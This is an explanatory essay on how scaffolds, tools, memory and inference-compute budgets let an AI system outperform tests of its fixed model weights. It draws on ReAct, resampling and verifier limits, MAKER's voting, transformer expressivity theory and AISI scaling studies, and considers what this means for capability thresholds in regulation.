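# Scaffolds, tools and inference compute: how far an AI system can exceed tests of its model alone

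## Models, systems and tests of the model alone

An AI product such as ChatGPT or Claude Code consists of a trained model and the ordinary software around it. Developers train the model at great expense and then mostly leave it unchanged. The surrounding software controls what text goes into the model, runs programs for it, stores notes between sessions and limits how long it may work on a task. Engineers can rewrite this software without changing the model, which may make the product much better at some tasks or hardly any better. Some proposals would prohibit AI above a capability threshold, usually superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all cognitive work. It therefore matters whether a regulator applies the threshold to the trained model alone or to the whole deployed product.

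Training produces a very large set of numbers called weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a neural network. A training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors on examples. The weights then stay fixed until someone trains the model again. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and links to other applications. A system consists of the weights together with the controlling software, tools, stored information and computing budget they run with.

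Regulators distinguish models from systems less consistently than engineers do. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found that most official definitions derive from OECD texts that left the boundary vague. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters and an architecture, and that a system adds other components, including an interface. A recital of the EU's AI Act, reprinted in *AI Act Documents*, similarly describes models as essential components of AI systems that "do not constitute AI systems on their own". Companies have already argued over the boundary. When privacy regulators pursued the facial-recognition firm Clearview AI, it replied that its algorithm and its database of facial data were separate technical components, which would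 make the algorithm neutral.

### From one call to an agent

In a single model call, software cuts the input text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through the network. The network uses its weights to compute a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the model outputs a stop marker or reaches a length limit. The call doesn't change the weights, and a later call can take account of it only if the new input includes the earlier text.

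A scaffold is software that calls a model repeatedly, feeds results back and controls what happens next. Engineers also call it a harness, as Anthropic does in the glossary for its coding product: "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." The program that runs a benchmark and marks the answers is also called a harness. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, distinguishes the two by timing, with an agent harness acting during the task and an evaluation harness acting afterwards. Macedo's definition of an agent harness has four parts: a loop, an interface to tools, some management of what enters the model's limited input, and at least one control (such as a test or a hard limit) that works whether or not the model follows instructions. This definition doesn't require any change to the model.

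In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) set out the basic loop and ran it on PaLM-540B, a Google language model whose weights they froze. One of their tests used ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, where a typical goal is to examine paper under a desk lamp. A run might begin with the scaffold sending the model the goal, a description of the room and a few worked examples. The model outputs a line of reasoning (find some paper, then a lamp, and lamps are usually on desks) followed by a command, "go to coffeetable 1". The scaffold passes the command to the game, which returns a list of what is on the table, including paper. The scaffold adds the list to the text so far and calls the model again. The model now outputs "take paper 2", and after that a command to go to the desk. If the desk has no lamp, the scaffold adds that to the text too, so the model can try somewhere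 else on the next call. When the lamp turns up, the model outputs "use desklamp 1" and the game ends.

All those calls used the same weights, and only the input grew. Yao and colleagues write $c_t$ for the context, which is the record of all observations and actions up to step $t$, and $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$ for the model's policy, which gives a probability for each possible next action. They also count a line of reasoning as an action, but it changes only the context, not the household.

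On 134 unseen games, the best prompt with reasoning succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 45% for the best prompt with commands alone and 37% for an earlier agent trained on 100,000 expert demonstrations for each type of task. The reason for the gain is less certain. According to *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024), success in this game depended on worked examples that closely resembled the task, and even replacing words in the examples with synonyms could reduce it. If so, the scaffold's contribution included a person's solution to nearly the same problem.

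### What can change while the weights stay fixed

Tools are programs that a model can call while it works, such as a code interpreter, a web browser or a proof checker. The model only outputs a request as text in an agreed format, and the scaffold recognises it, runs the program and returns the result. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) stress the difference between proposing an action and executing it, since the scaffold may check, repair or refuse the action first.

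Retrieval means fetching stored or online text and placing it in the model's input. In question-answering experiments, Yao and colleagues gave PaLM a deliberately weak form of retrieval, a search command that returned the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page. Current systems search the live web or a company's own documents. Retrieval lets the model use facts that were not in its training data.

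Memory files carry information from one session to the next. Claude Code loads a file of standing instructions that the user wrote, and also keeps notes that Claude writes from the user's corrections. According to Anthropic, the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index to those notes load at the start of every session. The behavior of such a system can therefore change between sessions even when the model's weights stay the same.

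Inference compute is the computing power used to run a trained model, as opposed to training it. A user can use more of it on longer reasoning before each answer, on more turns of the loop, or on several separate attempts. Separate attempts help only if there is a way to choose among them, either a majority vote or a verifier. A verifier is anything that judges whether a proposed answer is right.

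Evaluators usually limit inference compute with a token budget, the most text a model may read and write on one attempt. These budgets vary widely. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) put the typical published budget at 16,000 tokens for HealthBench, a medical benchmark, 64,000 for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and 1 million for FrontierMath's research-level problems. In their own experiments, they allowed 10 million tokens for HealthBench and FrontierMath and 5 million for Humanity's Last Exam.

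### Capability as a function

It helps to write measured capability as a function of all these things:

$$C(\text{weights}, \text{scaffold}, \text{tools}, \text{budget})$$

$C$ is the average score on a fixed set of tasks. The tools include stored information. A test measures $C$ at one point. If an evaluator keeps the first three arguments fixed and raises the budget, the scores form a capability curve. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of agents on medical tasks, uses similar notation. It treats an agent as a pair $(m, h)$ of model and harness, and gives each run a score between 0 and 1.

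The experiments with PaLM-540B give several results for a single set of weights. HotpotQA contains questions that require two or more Wikipedia passages to answer, and FEVER contains claims to check against Wikipedia.

| How Yao and colleagues ran the same weights | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 28.7% | 57.1% |
| Written-out reasoning, one answer | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| Written-out reasoning, majority vote of 21 answers | 33.4% | 60.4% |
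| ReAct loop with Wikipedia | 27.4% | 60.9% |
| ReAct loop, falling back on the majority vote | 35.1% | 62.0% |
| Majority vote, falling back on the ReAct loop | 34.2% | 64.6% |

On HotpotQA, the loop with Wikipedia did slightly worse than a plain prompt with no tools. In a sample of the loop's failures that Yao and colleagues read, 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful and 47% were reasoning errors, which include getting stuck repeating the same step. So a bigger system is not always better. More computing can also be wasted or even lower scores, as longer runs did in work that McFadyen and colleagues cite.

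The arguments of $C$ also interact. With the smaller 8- and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM, the ReAct loop performed worst of the four prompting methods that Yao and colleagues compared on HotpotQA, so a scaffold's effect on weak weights is a poor guide to its effect on strong ones. A large budget is useful only if the scaffold can use it. A long run soon produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the scaffold of McFadyen and colleagues replaced the earlier turns with a summary whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens.

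Elicitation is the effort to find the settings in which a given set of weights does best. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual techniques: better prompts, access to tools, choosing the best of several answers, agent scaffolds, and setups in which several copies of the model criticise each other. For given weights and a given budget, an evaluator would like to know the maximum of $C$ over all scaffolds and tools, but nobody can search all of them. Leaving aside noise and leaked test answers, any reported score is therefore a lower bound on that maximum, and the gap between them depends on how hard the evaluator tried.

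### Three kinds of weight-level test

Weight-level tests are of three quite different kinds: those that examine only the weights, those that examine only how developers trained them, and those that run them in one minimal fixed setting.

The method that takes the least effort is to count training compute. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model is presumed under the EU's AI Act to have "high impact capabilities" once its training has used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. (The same article also lets the Commission classify a model on other grounds, including benchmarks.) A developer can estimate the count before training starts, without having to elicit any capabilities. But the count doesn't measure $C$ at any point. It leaves out the scaffold, the tools and the inference budget, and it barely reflects how well the developer used the training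 compute. Bengio and colleagues note that distillation, in which a small model trains on the outputs of a stronger one, can give the small model abilities for far less than they would otherwise cost.

An evaluator can run the bare model on a benchmark, with a plain prompt, no tools and a small fixed budget. Humanity's Last Exam under its usual 64,000-token limit is roughly this sort of test. Such a test is easy to repeat and gives a fair picture of what the model can recall and work out unaided. It can't show whether the model would have found the answer with a search engine, or corrected its first attempt after running some code. It also can't measure performance on some tasks at all, because a model that cannot open files or run programs cannot repair a large software project, regardless of what it has learned.

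The remaining check runs every model in the same standard minimal scaffold. It counts as a weight-level test because only the weights vary, so differences in score reflect the weights. McFadyen and colleagues tested six models this way in a single ReAct-style loop, though with far larger budgets than usual. They describe the results as a lower bound on what simple, general methods can elicit. Such a test leaves out any scaffold that suits a particular model or task better. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the software benchmark SWE-bench Pro in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code.

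That gap of nearly ten points comes from one model on one benchmark and may not be typical. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared three harnesses across seven models on a set of hard tasks, and repeated runs with nothing changed to measure how much scores vary by chance. Each harness scored highest for at least one model, but the harnesses' average scores across all seven models did not differ. A standard scaffold may therefore rank models fairly but still understate the best a particular model can do.

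### Where further training begins

Fine-tuning trains a finished model on additional examples. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones. Both change the model's weights, so any gain they produce comes from training, even when the aim is to make the model work better inside a scaffold.

The difference can be large. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller PaLM models on 3,000 successful runs of the loop. This changed the loop from the worst method for those models to the best. On HotpotQA, the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter one. Specialised systems trained for these question sets scored higher still, at 67.5% on HotpotQA and 89.5% on FEVER, well above anything in the table.

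Surveys of improvements made after the main training run often group those that change the model's weights with those that don't. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* sorts these improvements into five categories. Prompting, scaffolding and choosing among candidate answers can leave the weights unchanged. The "data" category covers ways to produce better fine-tuning data, and teaching a model to use a new tool may also involve fine-tuning. An average improvement across all five categories therefore doesn't measure how much can be gained with the weights frozen.

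Reasoning models blur the line between what a model can do by itself and what inference compute adds. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, defines a reasoning model as a language model optimised to write out intermediate reasoning and to check itself more. Such a model gives better answers when it has more tokens to reason with, even though its weights stay the same, but it uses those tokens well because its developers trained it to. Guo and colleagues describe the same change in agents more widely. Developers now train planning, tool use and recovery from errors into the weights, which earlier systems left to the scaffold.

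Only a controlled comparison can distinguish gains due to training from gains due to the setting. The gain came from the setting if the same saved weights score higher in a new setting, and from training if new weights score higher in the old one. If a company releases a new model and a new scaffold together, readers can't tell from its headline score how much each contributed.

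## What theory says about the limits of fixed weights

Probability theory and theoretical computer science give some idea of what scaffolds and more inference compute can and can't add to a fixed set of weights. The simplest case is a system that tries the same problem many times.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose that one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, and that the system makes $k$ independent attempts. All of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

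$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p = 2\%$, then 100 independent attempts include at least one success with probability $1-0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. A 50% chance of at least one success takes roughly $0.69/p$ attempts, which is 35 here.

If $p$ is zero, the formula gives zero for every $k$. Exact zeros are unusual, because a language model normally gives every possible next token at least a tiny probability. But $p$ can easily be too small to matter. If $p$ is one in a billion, a 50% chance of success takes about 700 million attempts.

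The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which they rarely are in practice. They share the same weights and usually the same prompt, so a model that misreads a problem once will probably misread it again. A failed attempt is evidence that the problem is hard for this model, so the next attempt is more likely to fail too. An average score does not show how much the chance of success varies between problems. A model that scores 2% on a benchmark might have a 2% chance on every problem, in which case 100 independent attempts at each would solve about 87% of them. Or it might always solve 2% of the problems and never the rest, in which case extra attempts would add nothing.

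Real models fall somewhere between. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured coverage, the fraction of problems that at least one attempt solves. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of issues from real software projects, the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. If every issue had had a 15.9% chance, 14 attempts would have been enough to solve about 91%. The actual gain was still large, since the best system of the time solved 43% with a single attempt. (Later experiments trace such curves for newer models and other uses of inference compute.)

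A user who receives 250 proposed repairs still needs a way to pick out one that works.

### How the verifier limits the result

Suppose the system draws answers until a verifier accepts one, and then returns it. Let the verifier accept every right answer and a fraction $f$ of the wrong ones. Each draw is then right and accepted with probability $p$, or wrong and accepted with probability $f(1-p)$. Otherwise the verifier rejects it and the system draws again under the same odds. The probability that the first accepted answer is right is therefore

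$$\frac{p}{p+f(1-p)}$$

This expression doesn't depend on the number of draws. With $p$ at 2% and $f$ at 1%, the accepted answer is right about 67% of the time, whether the system can draw a hundred samples or a billion. If $f$ is 10%, the figure falls to about 17%. A bigger budget makes the system more likely to return an answer without making that answer more likely to be right.

| Wrong answers that the verifier accepts | $p$ = 0.1% | $p$ = 2% | $p$ = 20% |
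|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 95% | 99.6% |
| 1% | 9% | 67% | 96% |
| 10% | 1% | 17% | 71% |

Harder problems need better verifiers. For the accepted answer to be right 90% of the time, $f$ must be below about one ninth of $p$ when $p$ is small. A verifier that is good enough for problems the model solves one time in five may therefore be useless for problems the model solves one time in a thousand, which are the ones repeated sampling was supposed to help with most.

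Two checks can do better than one if their mistakes are independent. If each accepts 10% of wrong answers, only 1% pass both, which raises the share of accepted answers that are correct from 17% to 67%. Running the same tests twice doesn't help, because a wrong answer that passes the first time will pass again.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. As the verifier, they used each benchmark's original unit tests, which run the code on sample inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. They then used a much larger hidden set of tests to check which of the accepted programs were correct. One task was to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. One model's code also rounded every number down to an integer, but it passed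 because the original tests contained only integers.

Weaker models produced more of these false passes. For many of these models, the programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than a single unfiltered attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison. Such a model can't match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy by resampling against those tests, however many samples it draws. Similarly, in the table above, a lower $p$ gives a lower ceiling even when the verifier is the same.

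Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan also found that later attempts tend to be worse than earlier ones. They explain this with a model that divides tasks into easy and hard, which they fitted to Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In this model, 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and 42% are hard, with a 13% chance. The verifier accepts a quarter of wrong answers. The probability that a task is hard rises from 42% to 83% after one rejection and to 97% after two. On hard tasks, only about 37% of accepted answers are right. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, with these numbers the system should give up after two attempts, even if computing costs nothing.

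In their experiments, Stroebl and colleagues compared four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. When the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the reward for a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four. With smaller penalties, some models could benefit from many more attempts. The study covered only short coding tasks with human-written tests, and it did not try systems that keep refining a program after it passes, so the figure of five shouldn't be applied to today's coding agents. But the ceiling follows from arithmetic, and it applies to any system that returns the first answer an imperfect verifier accepts.

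The ceiling disappears if $f$ is zero. A proof checker comes close to this in mathematics, because it accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules. Someone still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended problem. With such a checker, repeated sampling can produce a reliable result even when $p$ is very small. In most other subjects, the verifier is likely to limit the results long before the budget runs out.

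### Error correction on long tasks

A model that is nearly always right on each step can still fail a task with many dependent steps. If each of 100 steps succeeds with probability 99%, all of them succeed with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. If the system instead runs each step three times and takes the majority answer, a step succeeds when at least two of the three answers are right. The probability of that is $0.99^3 + 3 \times 0.99^2 \times 0.01$, or 99.97%, so the whole task succeeds about 97% of the time. The system uses the same weights and three times as much compute.

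*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies a version of this method to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $D$ disks takes $2^D-1$ moves. In earlier tests, leading models asked to write out the whole solution did well up to five or six disks and then failed almost completely. The paper's system, MAKER, solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. It used gpt-4.1-mini, a small, cheap model without special training in long reasoning.

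The scaffold called the model separately for each move. The prompt contained the strategy, the current arrangement of the disks and the previous move, and the model output the next move and the resulting arrangement. The scaffold repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, then used that answer to build the prompt for the next move. It threw away any response longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, since these were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

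If the right answer has probability $p$ and competes with a single wrong one, it is the first to get $k$ votes ahead with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

With an error rate of one in 1,000, roughly gpt-4.1-mini's rate in its shorter responses, a three-vote lead reduces the error rate per step to about one in a billion. The chance that a million steps all succeed is then about 99.9%, compared with effectively zero without voting. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total number of calls for a task of $s$ steps grows as $s \ln s$. A trillion-step task would need only about twice the lead of a million-step task.

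Voting works without a verifier, but only if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. If it gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%, sampling until one answer leads by three votes reduces the chance of success from 40% to 23%. The model with a 2% success rate, which did well with 100 attempts and a perfect verifier, would usually gain nothing from voting.

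Mistakes also have to be reasonably independent. In two runs over the same 10,000 random steps, Meyerson and colleagues found no step that gpt-4.1-mini got wrong both times. But in the full puzzle, a few steps were much harder for the model than the rest, for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. When they kept long responses and repaired badly formatted ones, more steps had two wrong votes in a row than chance would predict.

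This kind of checking was possible because the puzzle's complete state fits into a short line of text and, under the given strategy, each state has exactly one correct next move. The scaffold could therefore count identical answers as votes. Because the correct moves were known in advance, Meyerson and colleagues could also measure the error rate on a sample and work out how many votes they would need. An agent repairing software or planning an experiment has none of these advantages. Two good plans may be worded quite differently, and a bad decision may not show until much later.

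The steps also had to be tiny. If each call covers several moves, votes agree only when the whole sequence matches, and the expected cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per call. Meyerson and colleagues note that they tested execution rather than insight, since the prompt contained the strategy and a person had already decided how to divide the task. They also acknowledge that a short ordinary program can solve the puzzle. In early experiments, they had the system work out for itself how to divide up the multiplication of large numbers, and they call the results promising. MAKER shows that a model's error rate need not limit the length of task that a system can complete, but it is much weaker evidence about tasks where the hard part is finding the steps.

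### What written steps add

Voting and resampling make existing abilities more reliable. A separate body of theory is about which computations a model could perform if its weights were perfect.

Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, no matter how hard the question is. Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity (2025) compares the trained weights to a fixed circuit and uses a class of problems called TC⁰ as a rough model of such networks. TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits whose number of layers stays constant as the input gets longer, and whose number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Each gate checks whether enough of its inputs are on.

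TC⁰ includes addition and multiplication, but probably not problems that have to be worked through in order. Suppose someone shuffles five cups with a long series of swaps and asks for their final arrangement. A transformer that answers at once has a fixed number of layers, so a long enough series will have more swaps than the layers can process, unless there is a shortcut nobody has found. If the model can write down the arrangement after each swap, it can read back the last one and work out only the next swap.

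Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed that how much these written steps add depends on how the number of steps grows with the length of the input, $n$.

| Written steps before the answer | What transformers can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | Slightly more at best, and only problems that a computer can solve with very little memory |
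| About $n$ | Everything a finite-state machine can recognise, including the cup problem, and some harder problems |
| Any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the class P, the problems an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is some power of $n$ |

The proof builds a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. Each token the transformer writes records one change to the tape. To read a position on the tape, the transformer looks back to the most recent token that changed that position, so $t$ tokens are enough to imitate $t$ steps of the machine.

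Researchers have since extended these results. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) finds that essentially all known results for transformers without written steps place them inside TC⁰, while transformers with unlimited steps can imitate any Turing machine. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) lists numerical precision, the type of attention and position encoding among the modelling choices that affect the results. But written steps help under more than one set of choices. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a similar result for networks with finite precision, in which written steps let a fixed number of layers solve serial problems that would otherwise need many more layers.

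The limits on answering at once are less secure than they look because they depend on a conjecture. Researchers have proved that transformers answering at once stay inside TC⁰, at least for the idealised networks in these proofs, but have only conjectured that the cup problem lies outside it. Proving strong general limits on TC⁰ circuits is still a central open problem, according to *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026). Conjectures of this type can turn out to be false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes how OpenAI disproved the exponential-time hypothesis in October 2026. This was a widely used assumption about how long it takes to decide whether a certain kind of logical formula can be made true. The disproof does not refute the conjecture about the cup problem, which is a different one.

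For a regulator, a more important limitation is that these theorems are about what some transformer could do. Merrill and Sabharwal choose the weights to suit the problem, and they note that their constructions do not imply that training would find such weights. They also expect that running a large model for a number of steps that grows as a power of the input length would often be intractable. The theorems establish that a score from a model that must answer at once is a poor guide to what the same architecture can do when it can write out intermediate steps, but they can't be used to predict how much a particular model will gain.

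### A fixed model with external memory

Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, proved that Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, with its weights frozen, becomes computationally universal when combined with an external memory and a simple loop. A model that can read only a limited amount of text has a finite number of possible inputs, so on its own it can't carry out every computation. The loop takes the next prompt from memory, inserts any stored values the prompt refers to, calls the model, and saves the values in the model's output. One of these values determines the next prompt.

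Schuurmans used this loop to run a universal Turing machine, which can run any computer program given enough memory and time. The machine has 15 internal states and two tape symbols. One state does the same thing whichever symbol it reads, so there are 29 cases to handle rather than 30. Schuurmans set the model to always choose its most probable output, ran the prompt for each case and checked that the output was correct. This completed the proof, because a longer computation only repeats these 29 cases.

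The result is correct, but we learn very little about the model from it, because a table with 29 lines could replace all 540 billion parameters and the system would be just as universal. The model could barely do what the table does. Schuurmans had to work hard on the prompts, and could not get reliable outputs for instructions of the form "if this, then that, otherwise something else". An earlier version of the work used Rule 110, a row of cells that each switch on or off according to their own state and that of their two neighbours. Eight short rules describe it completely, and it too can carry out any computation with the right starting row.

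*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) objects that the software between the model and the memory weakened Schuurmans's result, and argues that a language model can be universal without external memory. This removes one doubt about where the universality comes from, but it doesn't make universality more informative, since a device with eight rules also has it.

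### Why a threshold needs a stated budget

A universal machine can run any program, but someone has to supply the program and enough time to run it. Suppose a rule prohibited any weights from which someone could build a superintelligent system, with no limit on the scaffold or the budget. If a superintelligent program is possible, a scaffold could contain it and never call the model. The rule would then prohibit all weights, including those of a spelling checker. In the notation used earlier, the maximum of $C$ over all scaffolds, tools and budgets is the same for all weights.

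In mathematics, for example, a program with no trained model can eventually find a proof of any statement that has one, by trying every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and passing each to a proof checker. But with 50 different symbols there are about $10^{170}$ strings of length 100, so it would never reach an interesting proof in practice. A trained model is valuable because it proposes good candidates early. In the first formula, better weights raise $p$, and the difference between good and bad weights is how much compute the search takes.

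Whether a system crosses a threshold can therefore depend entirely on the budget. Suppose the threshold is solving half of a set of problems, and the system has a perfect verifier and a model with a 2% chance of solving each problem on each attempt. If an attempt costs one dollar, the system solves about 18% of the problems with \$10 per problem and about 87% with \$100. Neither figure is the model's true capability. A rule that left out the budget would not determine whether the system crosses the threshold, and two testers with different budgets could reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

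The budget may need to limit time as well as money or tokens. A hundred separate attempts can run in parallel and finish as quickly as one. MAKER could also collect its votes in parallel, but it had to make its moves in order, because each prompt depended on the previous result. At one second per move, a million moves take about 12 days, however many computers are available. A limit on elapsed time would therefore rule out some systems that a limit on spending would allow.

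A threshold also needs a limit on the help that people build into the scaffold. MAKER's prompts contained a complete strategy for the puzzle, and the scaffold for the household game contained worked examples of very similar tasks. With enough help of this kind, the system's score measures what its designers already knew. The limit should still allow general instructions that an operator could write without knowing the answer, because a test that excluded them would understate what the deployed system can do.

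## Experiments that give the same model more inference compute

Formulas can't predict how much a particular model gains from a larger budget, because the gain depends on how difficulty varies between tasks and on how well the model detects its own mistakes. In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a controlled study of this gain. They kept the scaffold fixed and let each run continue far past the point where most evaluators stop.

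### One scaffold, much larger budgets

The main experiment tested six models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. The models attempted FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam, HealthBench, TerminalBench (practical command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs). McFadyen and colleagues also reanalysed earlier AISI results on two cybersecurity benchmarks, bringing the totals to 12 models and seven benchmarks.

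Every run in the main experiment used the same simple ReAct loop, with automatic summaries of earlier turns. The models could run code on the software and mathematics tasks but had no tools on the other two benchmarks. Each run could include up to 999 answers, and after each one the scaffold prompted the model to refine its answer or try something quite different. In half the runs, the scaffold also reported whether the answer was right (or its points on HealthBench, which gives partial credit) and ended the run at the first right answer. In the other half, it confirmed only that the answer was saved. The scaffold also ended a run if the model submitted three equivalent answers in a row.

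The table shows how many points the six models gained on average when the budget rose from the highest that published evaluations typically allow to the one used in this study.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Budget in the study | Gain when told if right | Gain when not told | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.9 | 11.4 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 15.5 | 8.3 | 11.9 |
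| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The gains differ partly because the increases in budget differ. On TerminalBench the budget grew by less than half and scores rose by 1.3 points, which is equivalent to about 9 points for a tenfold increase, not far below the rate on FrontierMath. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench when the budget ran out. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose much more slowly at this end of the range, by about 1 point for a tenfold increase. The clearest negative result was on HealthBench, where more than 600 times the usual budget added almost nothing.

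AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a blog post about the same research, reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks. This differs from the table because the post measures the gain from 1 million to 10 million tokens, whereas the table starts at 7.3 million and 16 million, by which point the models have already made most of their gains. Published token limits for these benchmarks range from under 1 million to the figures in the table. Evaluators therefore miss much of the gain from extra compute if they use the lowest limits, but little if they use the highest.

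The FrontierMath result is less certain than it looks because it comes from only 12 problems, the margin of error is nearly as large as the gain, and the newer models may have seen some of these public problems in training.

A small gain may mean that the model stopped before using all of the millions of extra tokens available to it. When the scaffold gave no feedback, more than 90% of runs on each benchmark except TerminalBench ended with tokens left because the model kept repeating its answer. A scaffold that pushed models towards new approaches might make better use of the same budget.

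McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total token budget, counting a task as solved if any run submitted a right answer before its tokens ran out. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the budget raised the share of solved questions from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, it added only about 3 percentage points, and only when the total budget was close to its maximum, because a short run on such tasks often stops before making much progress. Evaluators who set a fixed budget therefore also need to specify how the system may divide it.

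### What logarithmic growth costs

AISI has found a fairly regular pattern in its cybersecurity tests. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In symbols, if $S_0$ is the success rate at a budget of $B_0$ tokens and $b$ is the gain from each doubling, then

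$$S(B) = S_0 + b \log_2 \frac{B}{B_0}$$

Solving for the budget gives $B = B_0 \cdot 2^{(S-S_0)/b}$, so the budget needed rises exponentially with the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. This 25-fold increase adds 25 percentage points, or about 5.4 per doubling, so going from 25 million to 50 million tokens helps no more than going from 2 million to 4 million. At the same rate, reaching 55% would take 1.25 billion tokens, and reaching 80% would take about 31 billion.

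The first increases in inference compute are cheap. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about \$10 on average and at most \$60. If the cost of the most expensive run grew in proportion to its tokens, 1.25 billion tokens would cost up to \$1,500 and 31 billion up to about \$37,000. A government or a large company could easily pay that for one important task, but an evaluator who needs several runs on each of a hundred tasks probably could not. Each halving of token prices would let the same budget cover only one more doubling of tokens.

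The formula can't hold indefinitely, since no success rate can exceed 100%, and a particular model may level off much earlier. Irregular suggests tracking the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. On difficult tasks, the cost per success fell at first as the budget grew, because very short runs rarely succeeded. It rose again at larger budgets, as more of the extra tokens went to runs that had already gone wrong.

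Long tasks may explain part of the pattern. Across 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time a skilled person would need. The tokens required grew roughly as human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task ten times as long took between five and ten times as many tokens. Each increase in the token budget therefore lets models complete some longer tasks. For example, one cybersecurity exercise would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

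A small token budget therefore lowers a model's measured time horizon. AISI uses the 80% time horizon, the length of task (in expert working time) that a model completes 80% of the time. For the most capable models, AISI's estimate rises from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to 14 hours with 50 million, though the weights are unchanged.

The exact figure of 14 hours deserves little weight, because it is longer than any task the models attempted. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task takes 12 hours, only six take eight hours or more, and most of the human times are experts' estimates rather than measurements. AISI chose the limit of 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time, and says that without it the newest models succeed too often to calculate a horizon. It seems safe to conclude that the smaller budget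 hides a lot of ability on these tasks, but the factor of seven is uncertain.

### Newer models and larger budgets

According to AISI, a larger token budget mostly made a test more expensive before November 2025, because models lost track of their work or couldn't recover from a mistake. Newer models can keep making progress for much longer. AISI calculates that the trend in cybersecurity time horizons over the past year is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A test that keeps the same small budget every year could therefore underestimate both how capable models are and how fast they are improving.

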